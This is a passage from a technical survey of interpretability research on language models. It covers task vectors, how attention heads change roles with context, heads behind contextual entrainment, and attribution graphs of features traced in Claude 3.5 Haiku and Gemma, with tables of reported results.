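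Their results with Llama-13B also suggest that "a single example" does not mean an ordinary one. On grammatical tasks such as forming plurals, a vector from ten examples gave 85% accuracy, compared with 56% for a prompt containing one real example. The 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* instead describes a "representative" demonstration distilled from the originals, which fits these figures better. With a four-example prompt, accuracy on the mixed tasks was 67% with no vector, 70% with one, and 73% when the researchers inserted a separate vector at every arrow.

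### Vectors that form just in time

The 2023 studies looked for the vector at the end of the prompt. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also tested other positions, using three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In its prompts, every question and answer had a label followed by a colon. The vector from the colon just before an answer restored the task in a prompt without examples. Vectors from the other punctuation and labels, which also recur in every example, had almost no effect on most tasks.

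But simple classifiers could identify almost perfectly, from any of these tokens, which of 14 tasks was under way. Information about the task is thus present throughout the prompt in a form that does not by itself make the model perform the task. The usable task representation forms shortly before each answer and then disappears. A researcher who relied on classifiers alone would wrongly conclude that the model keeps a steady one.

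On 12 of the 14 tasks, the vector improved with more examples at about the same rate as the model's own performance. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The model improved at these with more examples, but even with 32, the vector recovered less than half of the model's accuracy. This happened in all three models and in models from the Qwen3 family. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires keeping track of intermediate results, which a single vector may not capture. Their method replaces one vector in one layer, so it could also have missed a representation spread over several.

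In a chained task, such as giving the antonym of one word and then the capital of a country, the vector at the colon before the answer covered only the first subtask, and accuracy on the later ones fell sharply. Vectors for the later subtasks formed at the commas between the answers. Inserting only those vectors did not fully restore accuracy on the later subtasks, so Li and colleagues think the information is spread over the colon and the commas. When a task repeated one operation on several words, or rearranged a whole list, a single vector was sometimes enough for the entire answer.

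*One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) assembles a much larger set of 3,096 tasks, with 30 input-output pairs each, and its results support the same conclusion. According to the 2026 version of the paper, task vectors in Llama-3-8B worked best around layer 15, their success varied considerably with the type of task, and complex tasks relied on several vectors for different subtasks.

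### The same task in different words

A vector that represents a task should not depend on how the prompt presents the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when they came from open-ended and from multiple-choice questions. Yet Nadaf found that a vector from one wording usually worked almost as well with another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the drop was below ten percentage points for plurals, antonyms and the past tense. Once he controlled for the task, the alignment between two vectors barely predicted whether one would work in place of the other. His wordings were all open-ended, which may explain some of the difference between the two results. Quite different vectors also seem able to trigger the same procedure, so a large angle between two vectors is weak evidence that their procedures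 differ.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a representation that depends less on the form of the prompt in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They converted the outputs of individual heads into tokens and looked for words that describe the task. For antonyms, some heads produced "opposite" and "reverse". They call these lexical task heads, as distinct from retrieval heads, whose output contains the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples. By contrast, Davidson and colleagues had earlier found that function vectors from instructions and from examples come from mostly different heads.

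A head qualified as a lexical task head if its top ten tokens included one matching word on just a tenth of the prompts. Because this criterion is lenient, the causal tests matter more than the percentage. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average outputs from one kind of prompt and inserted them into a prompt that gave only the query, such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, naming the currency, did not have this effect. The improvement varied by task, with the heads accounting for between 10% and 90% of performance.

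These heads also help explain why a model can fail at a task it knows. For example, a model asked which company makes the Bluesmobile, the car in *The Blues Brothers*, may name the film instead of Dodge. The lexical task heads were less active in such failures, and strengthening their output corrected the answers to some of the prompts. The model could perform the task but activated it too weakly to override the simple association between the car and the film.

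### Primitive, pointer or compressed structure

The mechanism that writes the vector has a good claim to be a primitive. It gathers evidence about the task and puts the result where the next answer will begin. In Todd and colleagues' work, one small set of heads does this across more than 40 tasks. The function is constant only at this level of description, since one of Yang and colleagues' heads produces "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a manufacturer. A catalogue would be better with one entry for the mechanism than with one for each word it can write.

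An individual vector is more like a pointer, which is a short reference to something stored elsewhere. Ten binary digits are enough to pick out any of 1,000 procedures, however long. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) corrupted prompts that asked for various kinds of fact and then restored only part of the residual stream in Llama-3-8B. Restoring about 70 of its 4,096 dimensions recovered 79% of the lost accuracy, and restoring all the others recovered none. This suggests that the signal is compact, but they caution that it does not make the whole circuit low-dimensional.

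A compact vector therefore does not shorten the explanation of the task very much. It explains how the model selects the wiring for a task, perhaps by changing what a fixed set of heads reads. Researchers still have to describe that wiring (w in the earlier calculation) and anything the catalogue does not cover (s). The vector is not itself a compressed form of task-specific structure, because nobody can recover the procedure from it without the rest of the network. It would look much the same whether the procedure it selects combines shared parts or is entirely specific to the task.

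Tracing what the vector activates in later layers could distinguish these possibilities. If the vector for "give the capital of the last item" points to a combination, it should activate both the heads that select the last item when the model only has to copy it and the heads that retrieve a capital when the prompt names only one country. This is plausible for some pairs of operations, since adding their vectors worked. For chained tasks, the model seems to form a new pointer before each part of the answer, so much of the combining happens outside any single vector.

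## The same attention heads under different instructions

A task vector can switch a model from one task to another without changing any weights, so many of the same attention heads must contribute to a different result. This counts against the constancy claim, that a part keeps its function in every task, only if some heads change function rather than perform the same function on different inputs.

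### Three facts and two questions

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) kept the information in a prompt fixed and changed only the question. Each prompt names three points in a small network, here called A, B and C, and states whether each of the links A → B, B → C and A → C is present. The first question is whether A → B and B → C are both present, forming a path from A to C through B. The second is whether the direct link A → C is present. If A → B and B → C are present and A → C is absent, the model should answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

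The researchers picked three attention heads, H1 to H3 in order of depth, and one later point in the residual stream. They did this in five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. To measure influence, they shifted one head's output up and then down by two standard deviations, along the direction that best separates the two instructions. They recorded where a later site ended up along its own such direction, z:

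influence = (z after the upward shift − z after the downward shift) / 4

If the two shifts leave a later head at 0.03 and −0.05, the influence is 0.08/4 = 0.02. The effect can pass through any component in between, so influence is not a measure of a direct connection. Importance is how much the answer depends on a site:

importance = margin of the intact model − margin with the site's output replaced by its average

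The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong answer. A head can be equally important for two questions but affect different later components in each.

Influence changed with the question in all five models. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, H1's influence on H3 was 0.0107 for the path question and 0.0238 for the direct-link question. Its influence on H2 was −0.0145 for the path question and almost zero for the direct-link question. In the other four models, the largest changes were in H2's influence. For the direct-link question, H2 had more influence on H3 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and less influence on the later residual point in Qwen3-14B and Falcon-H1-7B.

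Mohapatra and Bassett also report that the pattern of influence changed more than the pattern of importance. For each measure, they listed the values under each of the two questions and calculated the angle between the two lists. An angle of 0° means that the proportions stayed the same. The angle was larger for influence in all four models they compared, but the residual point makes this comparison misleading. It carries the combined output of everything before it, so it dominates the importance lists and hides changes among the heads. The next table leaves it out.

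| Heads only | Change in influence | Change in importance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 8.5° | 12.7° |

Influence now changes less than importance in two of the four models, and none of the differences is statistically clear. The experiment supports the claim that a head's influence depends on the question, but not that influence depends on the question more than importance does.

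### Changing which fact a head responds to

In a second experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett instructed the models to say either whether the link in Fact 1 was present or whether the link in Fact 2 was. They averaged the difference in activations between these two instructions, much as others had extracted task vectors, and added it before layer 12 while the prompt still contained the question about Fact 1. They also did the reverse. Gemma and Qwen switched to the other fact on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different right answers, and stayed correct on the 512 where the answers were the same. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

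They then changed the facts in the prompt one at a time and measured the squared distance between each head's outputs before and after the change. The table gives these values, before and after the edit, when the question in the text is about Fact 1.

| Head | Response to Fact 1 | Response to Fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
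| Qwen H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

The two facts almost exactly trade places. We can describe H3 as responding to whichever fact the model is currently asked about, which means the edit didn't change its function. This is better than describing H3 as responding to Fact 1, which would mean the edit completely changed its function, because it covers both conditions.

H3 itself probably doesn't choose the fact. After the edit, most heads in the last third of each model had switched facts in the same way. Restoring the pre-edit output of H2 or H3 alone undid at most 1.6% of the change in the answer's margin. Earlier layers may already have selected the fact, so that later heads receive little information about the other one.

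### Predicting one head from another

If a head's effect depends on context, a prediction that uses the context should be more accurate than one that ignores it. To test this, Mohapatra and Bassett shifted H2 in two directions on each prompt and recorded how H3 changed. They summarized the result as a matrix M, where M·d predicts the change in H3 when H2 changes by d. For each prompt, they computed one matrix with the edit in place and one without it.

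They then replaced H2's output with its value from a prompt that differed in one fact, and predicted the effect on H3. In Gemma, the map for the current condition had a mean squared error 53.6% lower than that of the two maps' average. In Qwen, its error was only 5.0% lower. A comparison with predicting no change leads to a different conclusion from these figures, which suggest that context matters ten times as much in Gemma.

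| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Error when predicting no change | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Error of the averaged map | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Error of the matched map | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |
| Share of the response explained by the averaged map | 60.5% | 15.2% |
| Share of the response explained by the matched map | 81.7% | 19.4% |

In Qwen, even the matched map explains less than a fifth of what H3 does, so choosing the right map can't reduce the error by much. The averaged map explains 74% as much as the matched one in Gemma and 78% as much in Qwen. Both ratios are close to the 75% we would expect if each map were useful in its own condition and predicted nothing in the other. Averaging would then halve a correct prediction, and half of a perfect prediction leaves a squared error of one quarter. Context therefore seems to matter about equally in the two models. The models differ in how well two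 test shifts and a linear map describe the effect of H2 on H3, and this description is poor in Qwen.

The relevant context can include the facts as well as the question. Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph tasks and asked the models whether two links were both present. If one link is absent, the other cannot affect the answer. The same shift in H2 produced a stronger response in H3 when the link it represented could affect the answer than when it could not. The response was 1.40 times as strong in Gemma and 1.53 times as strong in Qwen. After the researchers subtracted the effect of scrambled shifts, however, this difference remained for only one of the two links in Gemma.

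Their hypothesis came from network neuroscience, where the same brain regions take part in different tasks but the relationships between their activity change. They use the brain only as motivation and a parallel. They also cite work that predicts a region's activity during a task from connections measured at rest, so a fixed description can still be useful when these relationships change.

### Heads that make a model repeat a distracting word

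Research on distraction gives more support to the constancy claim. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model gives "Tokyo" a higher logit than it would without the first sentence. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment, and found that even a single random word has the effect. For each of 15 kinds of fact, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for heads whose removal reduced the effect. Each search found between 30 and 110 of the model's 1,024 heads, and the sets differed from one kind of fact to another. They concluded that the heads are specific to the kind of fact, and criticized earlier work that assigned heads fixed roles.

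Their appendices weaken this conclusion. Five searches on the same relation, countries and capitals, returned sets of heads with an intersection over union of only 0.32 to 0.55, so the sets can differ even when the task is the same. Removing the country–capital heads also reduced distraction on all 14 other relations. For a country's largest city, it raised the correct answer's lead over the distracting word from 8.68 to 13.27 logits, nearly matching the 13.35 reached by removing that relation's own heads. For the colour inside a fruit, it raised the lead from 0.97 to only 4.59, while removing that relation's own heads raised it to 11.16.

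Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, looked for a core set of attention heads shared across relations. They used 19 relations in four families, including part–whole relations and taxonomy. They selected 80 heads in each search, one of which used a mixture of all the relations. Recovery is how much removing the heads increases the correct answer's lead, divided by how much the distracting sentence had reduced that lead.

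| Heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found on the mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
| Found on the relation being tested | 1.40 |
| Found on that relation's family | 1.31 |
| Found on the family, excluding the general heads | 0.96 |
| Heads that the searches rarely selected | 0.08 |

On average, the general heads worked at least as well as those found for the specific relation. Values above 1 mean that removing the heads did more than cancel the distraction, so these figures overstate how precisely the heads account for it. In a gentler test, Zheng and Shi replaced the heads' outputs with those produced without the distracting sentence. This recovered 60% of the loss when done to the general heads and 6.5% when done to rarely selected heads.

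The general heads also turn up in the narrower searches. A single-relation set contained 33 of the 80 general heads on average, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi emphasize that 75 of the 80 appear in at least one single-relation set, but this is less informative because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of them.

The heads still had the most effect on the relation they were found on, raising the lead by 4.72 logits there, 3.16 on other relations in its family and 2.80 on relations in other families. Zheng and Shi divided the heads into general, family and relation-specific groups. The effects of removing each group approximately added up, and the general group contributed most. Allowing the groups to interact raised the variance explained only from 57.2% to 57.8%. The joined string-operation circuits had interfered with each other much more.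 Results were similar in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

These findings are compatible with those on the graph prompts. The 19 relations all involve the same kind of task with different subject matter, whereas Mohapatra and Bassett changed what the model had to do with the same facts. Recovery and importance also both measure an effect on the answer, so the general heads could affect the answer similarly for every relation while influencing different later components.

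A larger change of task can reverse the effect of a group of heads. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) identified six heads in Pythia-410M that pushed the model away from the right answer when it had to infer a numerical rule from four examples. Removing them raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. On an antonym task, removing the same heads lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56. The model was barely better than guessing on the rule task, so the heads may have been doing something there that is useful on other tasks. A head that always copies would also help on some tasks and hurt on others, without changing its function.

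### A catalogue entry that takes an argument

A catalogue could allow for this by treating a primitive as a function whose argument comes from the prompt. For "respond to the requested fact", the argument is the choice of fact. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general primitive in Llama-70B. When the prompt contains a list of things and a request for the fruit, a few heads in the middle layers encode "is a fruit" in their queries and attend to the matching item. The researchers copied these queries into a prompt with a different list and a request for a vehicle. The model then answered with the fruit from the new list 86% of the time.

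The same heads also worked for finding a person by profession (84%), and less well for finding one by nationality (50%). A single entry, "attend to the items that satisfy the condition in the query", therefore covers many tasks. Each task needs only its own condition, which adds little to the description length calculated earlier. But the heads almost never worked for rhymes (4%), and they mattered much less when the question came before the list. In that case, the model relies more on marking each item as a match or not as it reads it.

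The objection to entries of this kind is that they can make the catalogue uninformative. Every head's output is a function of its input, so "its effect depends on context" is true of any head, and the full weights would count as a perfect entry. An entry explains something only if a few values summarize the relevant context and the same rule holds on new prompts. The filter heads meet both conditions within their limits. The maps from H2 to H3 have not been shown to meet the second, because each was measured on the same prompt it was used to predict. Mohapatra and Bassett say the next test is prediction on new graphs and instructions.

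It is unclear how many values an entry needs, because the relevant context can be narrower than the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that circuits found on one variant of a task worked on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. But *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced name completion one prompt at a time and found that the circuits cluster by sentence format. An entry might therefore need only a few values, rather than one for every prompt.

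Leaving context out of the catalogue would shorten its entries but defeat much of its purpose. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced each head's attention with its average from one type of token to another over a large body of text. In three Pythia models, this did not increase prediction error early in training. It began to increase error around the point where induction appears, and the effect grew as training continued. A catalogue of average behaviour would therefore describe a model well early in training but would leave out induction once the model had developed it.

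Like successor heads, most heads seem to combine several functions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small do at least two different tasks. One of them copies digits and also helps to predict strings of encoded characters at the end of web addresses. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of 1,024 heads into twelve operations, such as looking at the previous token. Excluding attention sinks, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the median head's attention. A usable catalogue would therefore have to list functions instead of heads and state when a head performs each one, but nobody has yet worked this out for most heads.

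## Reusable and special-purpose features in attribution graphs

A catalogue organized by function needs units smaller than attention heads, and it needs to cover the MLP blocks, which the known primitives mostly leave out. Researchers at Anthropic have worked on both problems by describing what the MLP blocks do in terms of millions of features. They then draw attribution graphs, which show how features influenced each other and the output on a single prompt. Because a graph shows both the features and their connections, finding the same features in the graphs of unrelated tasks is fairly direct evidence of reuse.

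### Building a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates a model's MLP blocks using features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one. A single feature can therefore represent a concept used across many layers, instead of a series of near-identical features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

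Circuits made of features can be much smaller than circuits made of neurons. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), about 100 dictionary features explain most of how a 70-million-parameter Pythia model makes verbs agree with their subjects, while roughly 1,500 neurons explain only half. The advantage isn't always so large, since Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for a similar task in a bigger model.

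In an 18-layer research model, replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only half of a set of prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes, which supply the difference between the MLP outputs and the transcoder's at each position and layer. They also freeze the attention patterns and the layer normalization divisors at their values in the original model. The corrected network reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, though it may get there by different steps. Error nodes influence later features, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from.

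With attention and normalization frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

Here a(s) is how active the source feature is on this prompt, and w(s → t) is how much each unit of that activity adds to the target feature's input. w(s → t) sums over every direct route between the two features, whether the signal stays at one position or attention heads carry it to another. Routes through a third feature appear as separate edges.

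The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that input passes a threshold. For example, suppose one source has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives edges of 2 and −0.6, so the target's input is 1.4. With a threshold of 1, the target is active, but it would be inactive without the first source.

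Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output along all paths and discard the weakest nodes. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Researchers do the last step by hand. They read samples of text on which a feature is active, label it, and merge features with similar roles on the prompt into a "supernode". In one graph, the model abbreviates "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this task, so the researchers treat the three as one. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The simple diagrams in their papers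 are therefore handmade summaries of much larger graphs.

Researchers test these summaries by changing features in the original model, usually by setting a whole group of them to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Attention stays frozen during these tests, so a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost guaranteed to match the graph. The informative effects are those further along the path, especially those on the model's answer.

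### Adding 36 and 59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit separately. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95.

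The lookup step is necessary because a feature that detected a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers would also be active for a wrong sum. Its input is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. This means its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if it is active for both correct pairs, it must also be active for at least one of the wrong ones. The model therefore has to recognize pairs before it can represent sums. Using last digits reduces the number of pairs to 100, compared with 10,000 for the numbers from 0 to 99.

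Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each group in turn:

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| Number ends in 6 | The last-digit path weakens and the model answers 98 |
| Number ends in 9 | The last-digit path weakens and the model answers 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The rough path weakens and the last-digit path is unaffected |
| Lookup for 6 and 9 | The probability spreads over a range of about five numbers |

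The two paths are separable. The graph correctly identifies which path each feature belongs to, but it does not predict the exact answer after a change. Adding 9 to 9 could explain the answer 98, but the same reasoning predicts 92 in the second row, where the model answered 91.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that are not arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation starts at minute 6, and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature is active where the model predicts that the observation will end at minute 45. In another text, the model has to give the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model again has to add a number ending in 9 to one ending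 in 6. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected.

They labelled the features by hand, using text samples and plots of each feature's activity on all 10,000 addition problems. They did not sort every feature by how widely the model uses it, but their labels and examples suggest this division:

| Features | Apparent use | Evidence |
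|---|---|---|
| Lookup for 6 and 9 | Many tasks that involve addition | Text samples, and the intervention on the citation |
| Sum near 92 | Addition problems of about this size | Activity on the 10,000 problems |
| The prompt is mathematical; the answer is a number | Almost any numerical prompt | Labels from text samples |
| The journal began around 1960, or in a year ending in 0 | Citations | Labels from text samples |

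The citation graph contains five features recognizable from the simple arithmetic graphs and two sets of features about journals. This is what we would expect from composition, where a shared mechanism gets its inputs from some task-specific structure. However, Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition and how it picks the numbers to add, so a large part of the account of how the features connect in this task is missing.

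"Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" recurs in other tasks, as a catalogue entry should, but it covers only one pair of last digits. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit addition alone. A single entry for looking up the last digit of a sum, with the two endings as arguments, would be more useful, much as one entry for filter heads covers many conditions.

The effect of a lookup feature also depends on the rest of the prompt. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 still push the model towards saying "9", but they also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features that respond to the type of expression help the second effect outweigh the first. The lookup features still detect the same thing, so their function changes only if we define it by what their output contributes to the answer. The same was true of the induction heads in the name-completion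 circuit.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, "capital" features activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-naming features both activate a group of features that makes the model more likely to say "Austin".

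Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but left the "say a capital" group almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model answer with words that are not capitals. The researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap also worked with places that are not US states, though some needed stronger activation.

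The graph also contains direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" features. The model therefore combines two facts while also using a direct association between the two cities. The swap left the "Dallas" features in place, so the route through the state can outweigh the direct association. The swap does not measure how much each route contributes on the unaltered prompt, because the researchers can inject features more strongly than the model would activate them itself. One successful prompt also does not show that the model can combine any two facts it knows.

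Here too, Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features, and sorting them by use depends on their labels and the comparison with Oakland. The "capital" and "say a capital" groups serve questions about any state. The "Texas" features are specific to a subject but not to this task. One of them responds to texts about law and government in Texas, which have little to do with finding the capital. No group in the diagram seems to exist only for naming the capital of a city's state. The task adds a set of connections, and those from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin" record the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. A full description would have to list every such fact, but it could describe the procedure once, because the Oakland graph has the same form.

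One feature in the Austin graph has no obvious counterpart in the catalogue. It is active when "Austin" is likely to come next, but it makes "Austin" less likely. The researchers often see such features in late layers and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence. The effect resembles copy suppression, although these features are in the MLP blocks and their role is still uncertain. If they work the same way across prompts, the catalogue is missing a general primitive.

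### What makes reuse hard to measure

We cannot infer how common reuse is from these cases, because the researchers selected them. They obtained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the graphs for those prompts capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Prompts on which the model uses shared, well-separated parts are probably easier to explain, so the published cases may be more orderly than the rest.

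Much of every graph consists of features that Lindsey and colleagues call "boring", such as those that activate when a prompt is about numbers. The model depends on these features, but they do not explain how it produces a particular number. These features would raise any measure of overlap between two numerical tasks.

Attention is a bigger gap, since many known primitives are attention heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its graph shows edges from "Sally" features to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably induction, but the graph leaves out the matching step because attention is frozen. On a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly shows that the model copied "B" but not how it identified B as correct. Attribution graphs for two tasks could therefore fail to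 show that both rely on induction.

Large dictionaries also tend to split one concept into several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became less general as the transcoder grew. A specific feature can take over part of a general one, so that the general feature represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Two prompts can thus depend on the same mechanism without sharing a feature, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the generalization they detect is a lower bound.

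That holds for individual features, but not necessarily for supernodes. Two groups with the same label could contain different features that do different things. When Ameisen and colleagues had only text samples, they made many labelling mistakes, even on arithmetic. For example, they mistook a lookup feature for 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next in the text. They found the error by plotting the feature's activity on all the addition problems, but no such check exists for most subjects.

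How many features attribution graphs share also depends on what counts as sharing. Lindsey and colleagues compared graphs for prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they call multilingual, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

There is causal evidence that this circuit has separable parts. When the researchers replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language, but only with the synonym features at six times their natural activation. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of such strengths as ad hoc, and suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. A graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another rank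 the measured effects fairly well (a correlation of 0.72), but are much less accurate many layers away from the feature that was changed. A separate question is whether the features are units of the original network or partly products of the transcoder's training.

Some of these problems would disappear if researchers could read the connections between features once, for all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for a sum ending in 5 received input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Reading the connections among all features is much harder, because two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* attributes this difficulty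 to superposition. So far, researchers have general descriptions of the connections only for narrow sets of prompts.

### Grouping features by rule

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) replaced the manual grouping with fixed rules. For each graph, a language model writes four or five short probe prompts about the relevant concepts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The researchers record where each feature is active across the probes. The rules classify a feature by whether it responds to one word, responds to a family of related words, is active throughout the prompt, or promotes a word that comes next. For example, one feature was active at "is" in the original prompt. Across the probes it was also active at "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so its label under the rules was "Say (capital)".

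The study used Gemma 2 2B and a public transcoder with about 2.5 million features. The graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features, and the rules put 458 of them into eight groups. About 53% of the influence from the input words to the answer passed through these groups. In a public graph, a human annotator had put 21 features into five groups, which carried 30% of the influence.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by swapping entities. To make the model answer "Austin" to a question about Colorado Springs, they suppressed the groups from the Colorado graph and amplified those from the Texas graph, without freezing attention. Each question type has three kinds of group, for the item in the question, the intermediate concept and the answer, so there are seven possible combinations to edit. In the headline figures, a swap counts as successful if any of the seven worked after a search for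 a suitable strength. The next table compares these figures with results for the best single combination at a fixed strength and for two controls, editing random features from the same layers and editing the most influential features regardless of label.

| Question | Any combination | Best single combination | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
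| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly matter for three of the four question types, but the size of the effect is less certain. The experiment allowed a choice among seven combinations for the labelled groups but not for the controls, and another table in the paper gives 4.6% instead of 0.7% for random features on capitals. A swap also counted as successful if the right name, or part of it, appeared anywhere in a short continuation. But even with one combination for all states, the labelled groups did about ten times as well as either control.

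For paintings, the advantage over the most influential features was not statistically clear. Birardi and Paulo suggest that first names such as "Claude" have too many other associations, and that the groups for the painter and the first name overlap. Paintings also had the highest share of error nodes (17%), so less of the mechanism was available to edit.

The comparison with human labels used swaps from the other 49 states to Texas. The automatic groups for the Texas side succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38, while the human groups with shuffled labels succeeded for none. On average, an edit amplified 4 features with the human groups and about 97 with the automatic ones. A small set of features can therefore control the answer nearly as well as a large one, although it accounts for less of the graph.

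### How much influence the shared features carry

Successful swaps show that the labels pick out the right concepts, but not that several tasks use the same features. Birardi and Paulo come closer to this in their appendices, where they measure the influence of features that appear in two graphs. For Dallas and Oakland, the result was:

| Features | Number | Influence in the Dallas graph | Influence in the Oakland graph |
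|---|---|---|---|
| In both graphs, with the same label | 119 | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| In both graphs, with different labels | 29 | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| Only in the Dallas graph | 55 | 21.7% | – |
| Only in the Oakland graph | 62 | – | 19.5% |

Birardi and Paulo count features as common structure only if they kept their label. This is probably too strict, because 15 of the 29 relabelled features changed from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". These features appear in both graphs, so they can hardly be specific to Austin. They more likely favour state capitals in general, and the rules labelled them after the only capital in the probes. Counting all the features that occur in both graphs raises the shared influence to 62.9% in each graph.

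Dallas and Oakland are an unusually similar pair. They share 148 of 265 features, or 56%, while the average for two states is 46.5%. Across all pairs within each question type, the influence of features that kept their label was:

| Question | All layers | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 53.0% | 74.6% | 16.3% |
| Founders | 42.2% | 62.1% | 10.3% |
| Painters | 35.9% | 50.9% | 9.2% |
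| Authors | 25.3% | 39.7% | 4.3% |

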